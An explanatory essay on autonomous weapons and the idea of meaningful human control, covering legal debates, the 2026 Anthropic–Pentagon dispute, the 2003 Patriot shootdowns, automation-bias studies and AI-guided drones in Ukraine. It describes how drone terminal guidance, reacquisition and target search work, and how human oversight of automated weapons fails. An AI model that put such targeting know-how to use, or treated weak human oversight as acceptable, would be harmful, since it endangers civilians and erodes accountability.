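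Vagueness explains the spread of the idea better than its origin, but it didn't win everyone over. The United States held out for "appropriate" rather than "meaningful". In 2016, Richard Moyes of Article 36 defended "meaningful" because it was general and suggested human meaning rather than an administrative formality, while "appropriate" seemed to make the standard depend on the context. The United States preferred "appropriate" for much the same reason that Moyes did not: it allows a different level of human involvement for each weapon and situation. A proposal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) would replace both adjectives with "mindful", on the grounds that "meaningful" is too contentious and draws attention to the wrong parts of the human role. Another adjective seems unlikely to settle a dispute about how much human control to require.

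Focusing on human control also let negotiators avoid setting a technical threshold. Sauer thinks trying to define these weapons as a class was misconceived from the start, since almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions without looking any different. A duty to keep control concerns the relationship between people and machines, so it doesn't require a list of the parts that make a weapon autonomous.

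Sauer and the political scientist Elvira Rosert had earlier compared the campaign against killer robots with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2020), they found that campaigners had borrowed a method designed for recognisable objects, which was to name a category of weapon, stress that it harms civilians indiscriminately and demand a ban. They recommended a positive duty to keep human control instead, with more emphasis on dignity. This fits what happened in Geneva. But a rule could also avoid a threshold by limiting the area in which a weapon may attack, or how long it stays active, without mentioning humans.

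The last possible explanation is the image of the killer robot. Bode and Huelss argue that the "Terminator" picture of humanoid machines draws attention to sophisticated future weapons and encourages governments to wait and see whether they arrive. Simple weapons that already select targets get less attention. The image also suggests that a machine has replaced a soldier, which naturally raises the question of where the soldier went. It surely helped the campaign get into newspapers. Yet Pentagon officials, who had no wish to promote the image, centred their policy on human judgement in the same week.

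Human control probably became the central question mainly because of the definition and the law. They left campaigners, lawyers and officials worried about the same gap, and the phrase "human control" was vague enough to keep them all in the discussion. Concern for dignity explains why some people would still object to a machine that worked perfectly, though few military officials seem to share that objection.

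### What would make control meaningful

Article 36 tried to specify what it meant by "meaningful human control". In 2016 Moyes listed four requirements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the weapon and where it will operate; timely human judgement with some chance to intervene; and a system for holding people to account. Human presence alone would not meet these requirements, since an operator could have a red button but no idea what the weapon responds to.

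In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the military lawyer Merel Ekelhof examined how an air force already plans and carries out a strike. Before take-off, analysts study the target, lawyers advise on it, specialists estimate the harm to civilians, and planners choose the bomb and its fuse. The pilot flies to the release point with the coordinates loaded and may never see the target. If cloud covers it, the pilot has to trust that the others did their work.

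An ordinary guided bomb might fail a strict test of meaningful control if judged only by what the pilot knows and does. Ekelhof concludes that the control lies in the organisation and is spread over the targeting cycle, so asking what "the operator" controls can be the wrong question. This makes the American position easier to understand, but it also gives governments an excuse, because each participant can assume that somebody else exercised control, and an outsider would need the planning files to find out. Spreading control across the cycle works best for a fixed target that planners have studied for weeks, but much less well for a weapon that finds its target an hour after launch, when everyone in the cycle has finished their part.

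Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers of technology, proposed a test of human control that does not depend on where people are positioned. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If a commander has good reason not to fire when children are nearby, the system as a whole must hold fire in that situation. *Tracing* requires someone in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects.

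The conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. The operator with the fire button is in the loop but meets neither condition, because they add nothing to the weapon's response to its surroundings and don't understand what it does. A weapon could in principle satisfy both conditions with no one watching it.

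A Harpy searching for a warship's radar over open sea might pass. The only fact that matters there may be whether a hostile radar is transmitting, and the officer who launched the Harpy can know what it will do. Over a city the same Harpy fails the tracking condition, because its seeker can't respond to the block of flats beside the radar. The verdict changes with the surroundings, as most people would expect, whereas the categories of the loop give the same verdict in both places.

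The Zaporizhzhia drone is a harder case. If its developers trained it to recognise propane tanks because someone wanted to hit propane tanks, it followed human intentions well enough. The condition avoids this problem by requiring *moral* reasons, but it then also covers much of the law of targeting. In ordinary speech, at least, an unlawful attack can be under perfect human control, and a rule that requires only control would not forbid it.

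The main drawback of the two conditions is that they are hard to check. An inspector would need to know what the software responds to, what the commander had reason to care about and what the people in the chain understood. An army could apply the conditions in its own reviews, but a foreign government would have little chance of doing so.

### Is human control the wrong target?

In *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate*, the law professor Yuval Shany argues that the debate focuses on the wrong systems. Shany points to software that recommends targets or distributes them among artillery batteries. A person formally decides, so the software is not an autonomous weapon. But it may process so much data so fast that the decision is perfunctory, and armies already use it on a large scale. Shany expects governments to be reluctant to restrict such systems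 once their forces depend on them, so putting off regulation to deal with the rarer autonomous weapons first could make these systems harder to restrict.

This is mainly an objection to treating autonomous weapons as a separate category. Shany objects to targeting software because nobody may have meaningful control over it, so the standard of meaningful human control still applies and only its scope needs to grow. Campaigners can fairly reply, citing SIPRI, that widening the Geneva talks could force the negotiations to start over. But keeping the talks narrow doesn't help people attacked because an officer approved a machine's proposal with little scrutiny. Human involvement doesn't guarantee protection from weapons that are autonomous in the narrow sense either, since people were operating the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

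A more radical objection holds that autonomous weapons are already under human control. A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not state the organisation's own position, argues that a weapon's software is a set of human instructions and so a means of human control. On this view, machines don't make decisions in the relevant sense, so when an autonomous weapon is used, someone has already made the decision, only earlier and in more general terms. A soldier who fires a rifle decides on one target, while a commander who activates an autonomous weapon decides on something closer to a policy. Meaningful control then means whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that the attack follows the commander's intent and the law. Those measures will sometimes, but not always, require a human in the loop.

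The argument is a useful corrective to talk of machines that "decide" to kill. But commenters on the post objected that if a weapon learns from data, its programmers may not know what it has learned, and it is odd to say that they control behaviour they couldn't foresee. The post's defender replied that developers would have to keep the learning within tested limits, but conceded that it was unsettled whether they would have to anticipate every change in behaviour, and whether lawyers should review each new behaviour or the learning process.

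Even a weapon that doesn't learn poses a difficulty, because the legal duty to take precautions concerns the facts at the time of the attack. A manufacturer's programmer can tell a weapon years earlier to ignore vehicles below a certain size, but can't know that on the day of the attack a school will be using the building next door as a shelter. The weapon can apply a judgement about proportionality made in advance only if someone foresaw the relevant facts and gave it a sensor that can detect them. That may be possible in an empty stretch of sea, but it mostly isn't in a town, where someone who knows the present circumstances then has to judge.

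The post suggests that if dignity or public conscience requires a person to take part in killing, governments should state that requirement directly and not present it as a way of controlling the weapon. Both sides could use this distinction, which the debate has often blurred. A supervisor might be there to prevent mistakes, and governments can then compare the supervisor with a better sensor. Or the supervisor might be there because a person ought to make the decision whatever the error rate. "Meaningful human control" can refer to either purpose, though the two call for different rules.

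### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon in 2026

The wording of the directive became a commercial question in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered companies supplying AI models to accept their deployment for "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted that mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons stay off limits, while the Pentagon sought Claude for "all lawful purposes".

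In a statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. This objection, like much of *Losing Humanity*, concerns a machine's performance, so a better model might remove it.

The Pentagon argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because military policy or legislation already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. The relevant policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't contain the limit Anthropic wanted. It would let the department build a fully autonomous weapon around a language model if the design passed the tests and the senior officials approved. They could reasonably refuse on the same grounds of reliability that Amodei gave,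 but they could also approve, or the deputy secretary could waive the review. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't require senior review of a model that only proposes targets to an officer.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that the government should decide, because an elected government answers to voters for how it fights and a software supplier doesn't. A commander would not want to discover during a battle that a company's terms of use forbid an attack the law allows. But companies are usually free to decline a contract, and rather than just take its business elsewhere, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries.

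Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that it too would not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published is narrower, and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive does not require a human in the loop, so it is unclear which cases this covers. The contract also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing. OpenAI said that these references fix the standards in force at the time, so a later change of policy would not loosen them.

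OpenAI relied on cloud-only deployment as a safeguard. It would run its models in data centres, operate the safety software itself and keep its own cleared staff involved. It would not install the models on devices in the field, reasoning that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That reasoning holds for a weapon like the Zaporizhzhia drone, which had no link to an operator and carried its own computer. It is less convincing for a drone with a working data link, because a model in a distant data centre could choose the target and send it over the link. The distance would cause some delay, but many targets don't move. Cloud-only deployment would not prevent such a use, though OpenAI's other safeguards might catch it.

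The cloud condition is still easier to check than the clause on human control. A company knows whether it has handed over a copy of its model, but it may never learn how carefully an officer considered the model's answer, particularly on a classified network.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In San Francisco the company won a temporary block in late March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In late August the same court ruled for Anthropic again, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. Michigan Public covered the ruling in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But the ruling didn't oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the department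 planned to finish phasing it out by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, insisted Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the second law, upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court's decision depended on the meaning of "appropriate levels of human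 judgment".

By then the directive was under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, raised concerns about an update that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was partly worried about American troops. Hastily fielded weapons could fire on friendly forces, and an enemy might trick the weapons into an incident that cost the United States its bases in an allied country.

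A department can rewrite its own directive on its own authority, so some senators want to put parts of it into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defence bill would require human judgement, and would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share its AI safety test results with Congress. Such reports would give people outside the Pentagon some evidence about how the weapons behave. The bill does not specify what human judgement would involve.

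## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: human operators who could not judge in time

A law that requires human judgement assumes that the person in charge will be able to judge. Trained soldiers operated the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, yet in less than two weeks the batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and software classifies each one by characteristics such as its flight path and whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The classification appears as a symbol on the operators' screen. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator approves, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator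 stops it, which puts the human on the loop.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the origins of its automatic mode. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came out of the war confident in the system and then cut its crews' training and experience.

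### A Tornado returning to Kuwait

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars as the Harpy does, was flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, hitting the Tornado and instantly killing its pilot and navigator.

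The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes several failures that combined. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

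The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their practice had not focused on spotting false alarms. Nothing else the operators could see gave them a reason to doubt the symbol. Waiting would have been the most useful thing they could do, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

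US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but listed those rules among the causes.

It is less clear which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes it as operating "autonomously", but this means only that it was cut off from headquarters. The summary also says the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. But *Meaning-less Human Control*, by the political scientists Bode and Watts (2021), says the United States used Patriot in automatic mode in both wars against Iraq.

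### A navy jet and a missile that did not exist

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

According to Hawley, on 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

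The official account differs slightly. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain it had engaged an aircraft. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its public summary did not explain the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

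An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley doesn't say how long the director had, but Bode and Watts say Patriot operators have a few seconds to veto.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. It blamed the shootdowns on three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating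 suited a heavy missile attack, but this war did not involve one.

Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot mistakenly engaged only two of those flights, but it made just eleven engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles so heavily, even rare misclassifications can account for a large share of the alarms, and a crew that trusts every alarm will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

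### Would a rule about the loop have helped?

A rule requiring a human on the loop would have allowed both engagements, because soldiers were supervising the batteries and had the power to stop them. A stricter rule requiring a person to approve every attack would probably have allowed the first, since by the British account the crew decided to fire. The F/A-18 engagement is harder to classify. An officer's order caused the launch, but the officer did not mean it as permission to fire. The launch should count as a breach of the stricter rule, though the Army could have complied by adding a button that someone had to press before the battery fired.

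American missile defences had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the control station was enough to meet the requirement.

To judge whether to fire, an operator must not only be present but also have time, information from a source other than the software that raised the alarm, and some idea of when that software goes wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, but very little independent information or understanding of when the software went wrong. The tactical director did not realise what the order would do.

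### Bode and Watts on air defence

Bode and Watts argue that operators of air defence systems are often in this position. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states operate, recording which functions each system automates and how upgrades have changed them. They also examined the Patriot incidents and the shootdowns of three airliners, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020.

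Many of the short-range systems in the catalogue, including Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode. The longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten. Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had turned operators from controllers into monitors, whose job is "minimal but impossibly complex". They have little to do while the system works, but must understand it well enough to overrule it within seconds when it fails.

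Bode and Watts argue more broadly that decades of using such systems have created a norm in which governments treat this reduced role as appropriate, though they never openly decided to. A treaty could then require meaningful human control and change nothing, because governments would say their operators already have it.

There is good evidence that people accept a low standard of human control in air defence. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to "function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they operate within tight parameters, target munitions and let a person override them. If the main campaign for human control accepts a veto that a person may have only a few seconds to use, armies have little reason to offer more.

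The claim that the standard has *fallen* is harder to establish. The catalogue shows that weapons became more automated, but it can't show that officials once expected more of the operator. It draws on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries and press reports, which Bode and Watts acknowledge may overstate or understate what a system does. It also records what a system can do, but the mode crews use on a given day depends on rules of engagement that governments rarely publish. Bode and Watts could not establish, for example, whether the Iranian battery that shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020 was in manual or automatic mode.

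Excessive trust in machines does not fully explain the 1988 case. The American cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the system correctly showed it climbing. The captain had about four minutes, far longer than the Patriot crew. A nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat jet. Bode and Watts blame stress, an unfamiliar system and a confusing change of track number more than simple human error.

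### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can directly measure how often people defer to a machine, which accident reports can't show because they leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

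Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

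People changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. So people with a modest background seem to rely on the AI most, and those who know the most about AI seem to rely on it least. The other effects were small, with switching rising by about 1.7 percentage points when the AI was described as extensively tested and by about 3.5 points in harder rounds.

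These figures measure how often people changed their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they are not error rates. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, and it isn't unreasonable for someone who can't tell the aircraft apart to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The rate of switching was 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the paper's tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text. On either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5% against 4.6%),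 but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people rely on AI appropriately, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves have less need of advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools had become far more familiar.

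Neither experiment closely matches the conditions in a Patriot control station. Participants were not under fire, and they formed their own judgments before seeing the advice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the machine's classification first.

### Can better training and displays repair human control?

Many officers and engineers would reply that the shootdowns show bad preparation, which armies can correct. This is largely convincing for the Tornado. In the British board's view, a working IFF reply alone would have prevented the engagement, and tighter criteria or a safer route home might have too. Britain recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The US Army added incidents like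 those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications.

Hawley welcomed the changes but thought they were far from sufficient. As of 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved soldiers on before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as scripted.

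Some of the difficulty comes from the job itself, which the general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens, and the extreme situations in which an operator is most needed are hard to reproduce in a simulator. Better classification software should produce fewer false alarms, but it may also make operators less likely to catch those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

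Training and displays can therefore help a good deal when an operator has a minute to decide and another source of information, but not much when the operator has six seconds. In that case, someone has to make the real judgement earlier, when deciding whether to switch on automatic mode with friendly or civilian aircraft nearby.

Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them and are able to question the system's output. This is a much better rule than one that only requires a person to be present. If governments gave them access, outsiders could check parts of it, such as whether crews train on false alarms or have a data link to headquarters, but not what an operator understood when deciding whether to fire.

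### Why missile defence is the hardest place to require approval

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. This was about as strict as human control can be. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. It did no harm because there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

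Governments are unlikely to count on that kind of luck. Several missiles may arrive at once, and an operator who has to approve each interception could be overwhelmed. Hawley criticizes how the Army used automatic mode, but he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such an attack. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that the speeds involved left no alternative to using AI.

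Waiting for approval is also more dangerous for a defender, who may lose the ship or the base, than for an attacker, who often loses only an opportunity. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi jet that the ship had observed for an hour. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its commanders in the Gulf more freedom to fire, and the Vincennes shot down the airliner the following year.

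Governments can add that a missile has nobody in it, and the Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction in its exemptions for defensive weapons. But operators rely on the weapon's software to identify the target, and in both shootdowns the software had misidentified a crewed aircraft as a missile.

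## Drones in Ukraine that complete an attack after losing their operator

The Patriot crews had a working connection to their weapons but too little time or information to use it well. Drone pilots in Ukraine, by contrast, often lose the connection just before impact, after they have looked at the target on video and decided to attack it.

Many of the weapons used in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. The video and the steering commands usually travel by radio. A jammer drowns out the signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Armies put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the interference tends to get worse as the drone approaches its target. Terrain can also interrupt the signal, because a drone that dives behind a hill leaves the radio's line of sight.

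A drone can stay connected to its pilot through a fibre-optic cable, a thin glass thread that it unreels as it flies. Radio noise doesn't affect the signal inside, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but the drone can fly only as far as the thread reaches. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026) lists 231 fibre-optic models among those the ministry authorised between January and September.

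The other remedy is terminal guidance, which doesn't need the link to the operator. KSE Institute (2026), a research centre in Kyiv, says this guidance keeps drones effective under jamming, and that military AI in Ukraine still mostly has a human in the loop.

### Tracking, reacquisition and search

The pilot flies normally until the target comes into view, then marks it on the screen. With TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the guidance computer takes control for the final run once the camera confirms a visual lock, according to Defence Matters. The simplest software of this kind stores a small patch of the image around the mark and finds the closest match in each new frame. If the match has drifted left of the drone's heading, the drone steers left. It repeats this correction many times a second until it hits, without needing a radio.

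A New York Times Magazine report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes an attack of this kind at Borysivka. Russian jammers had stopped the first two attempts. For the third, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa pointed the camera at the eastern side of a building, and a colleague checked the image, then a digital map, and agreed that they had found the target. Lipa then flipped a switch and the drone dived by itself, continuing after it lost its signal on the way down.

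That was *tracking*, in which software follows an object that a person has marked. The software doesn't need to identify the object, so it can follow many kinds of target, but it can also switch to the wrong one. If a bus passes in front of a marked truck, a simple tracker may end up following the bus.

*Reacquisition* begins when the object disappears, for example behind smoke or trees. The software scans the area where the object was last seen, and if something there matches closely enough, the drone resumes its attack. *Search* starts without a marked object. People give the drone a location and a class of targets, and the software starts an attack when the camera detects one.

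Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from the target. It will fly unsupervised for 20 seconds, in which time a person on foot can cover nearly 30 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour about 280. The drone's assumed speed and distance are realistic. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that TFL-1 guides the last 400 to 500 metres. For the Lupynis-10, The Fourth Law's own drone, Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a range of 500 to 1,000 metres and a top speed of 80 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the drone takes 45 seconds to fly 1,000 metres.

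If the drone is tracking a target, a person has chosen that target. After losing the connection, the pilot can no longer change their mind, and so can't meet the legal duty to call off an unlawful attack. But a gunner can't recall an artillery shell either, and artillery shells aren't considered to choose their own targets.

With reacquisition, the pilot chose a particular truck, and the software judged that the truck emerging from the smoke was the same one. A person chose the target if that judgment was correct, but if it was another truck, nobody chose it, although the pilot would probably believe otherwise. In a search, a person has chosen only a type of target and an area. The Pentagon directive's and the ICRC's definitions of autonomous weapons include drones that search for targets but not those that only track them.

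All three drones fly unsupervised for 20 seconds, so a rule limiting how long a drone may fly without a link would treat them alike. So would a rule requiring every drone to have a link at launch.

### Prices, hit rates and numbers

Terminal guidance is cheap. The trade site DroneXL (2026) says The Fourth Law's modules were selling for around $70 in October 2025, while UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives the price in its title. The manufacturer Vyriy priced its Vyriy-10 drone, including the module, at 18,500 hryvnias, about $382, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). The companies say guidance adds roughly 10% to the cost, which would be about $35. That is lower than the other module prices, but by any of these figures the module costs much less than the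 rest of the drone.

The hit rates are less reliable. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation, which includes the final approach, raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so an army needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study is the most careful source for these figures, but it relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, and its data are from about 2024. It also notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target.

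TFL-1 hit its target in all of its first ten test launches, according to RBC-Ukraine. But ten launches is a small trial, and a module that hits 80% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in nine trials. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a combat hit rate of around 80%. The developers claim two to four times as many hits as without the module, but Defence Matters points out that no independent test data have appeared. Bumblebee's rate of "over 70%" comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL.

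Terminal guidance very probably helps a lot, since all these figures suggest it does and soldiers keep ordering the modules. How much it helps is uncertain, because none of the figures comes from an independent test. At a hit rate of 80%, one drone in five misses its target, and the published figures don't cover where those drones end up, which is what matters most to civilians.

The number of such drones in use is the least reliable figure. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. UAS Vision later reported that roughly 20 brigades were using TFL-1. According to DroneXL, last-mile targeting was already "standard practice" across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. That suggests rapid growth, but "standard practice" could mean that most units have some of these drones or that most drones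 have the module.

Ukraine also rewards units for using these drones. Units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment. Ukrainska Pravda reports that a strike with a TFL-1 drone earns extra points, each worth about 10,000 hryvnias of equipment. This gives pilots whose links keep failing a second reason to let the drone fly the last few hundred metres itself.

### Drones that search for a target

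Armies want drones that can track a target because of jamming, but they have other reasons to want drones that can search for one. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone pilots have become prime targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard said that one operator could control strikes on several targets at once, a great advantage to an army short of soldiers.

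Ukraine's defence intelligence agency says Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front by June 2025. The agency's claim is plausible because the V2U has a camera and the same Nvidia Jetson Orin computer as the Zaporizhzhia drones. Calibre Defence is more cautious. It says such a drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces if its developers had trained the software effectively, and that there is "likely a lot of nuance" in the assessment.

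The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, which includes the drone's code, is stronger. An expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer the drone was a preprogrammed tool that its developers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Local air defence officials said Russia had aimed these test drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea, with no known deaths so far.

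Many developers still say that full autonomy hasn't arrived. After more than a dozen interviews, Euromaidan Press concluded that no weapon could yet navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. One developer it quotes, however, said both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely. The disagreement is mostly about reliability. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that pilots could see, including tanks in open fields. An army can send a few unreliable drones at a city as an experiment, as Russia seems to have done, long before it would trust thousands of them near its own troops.

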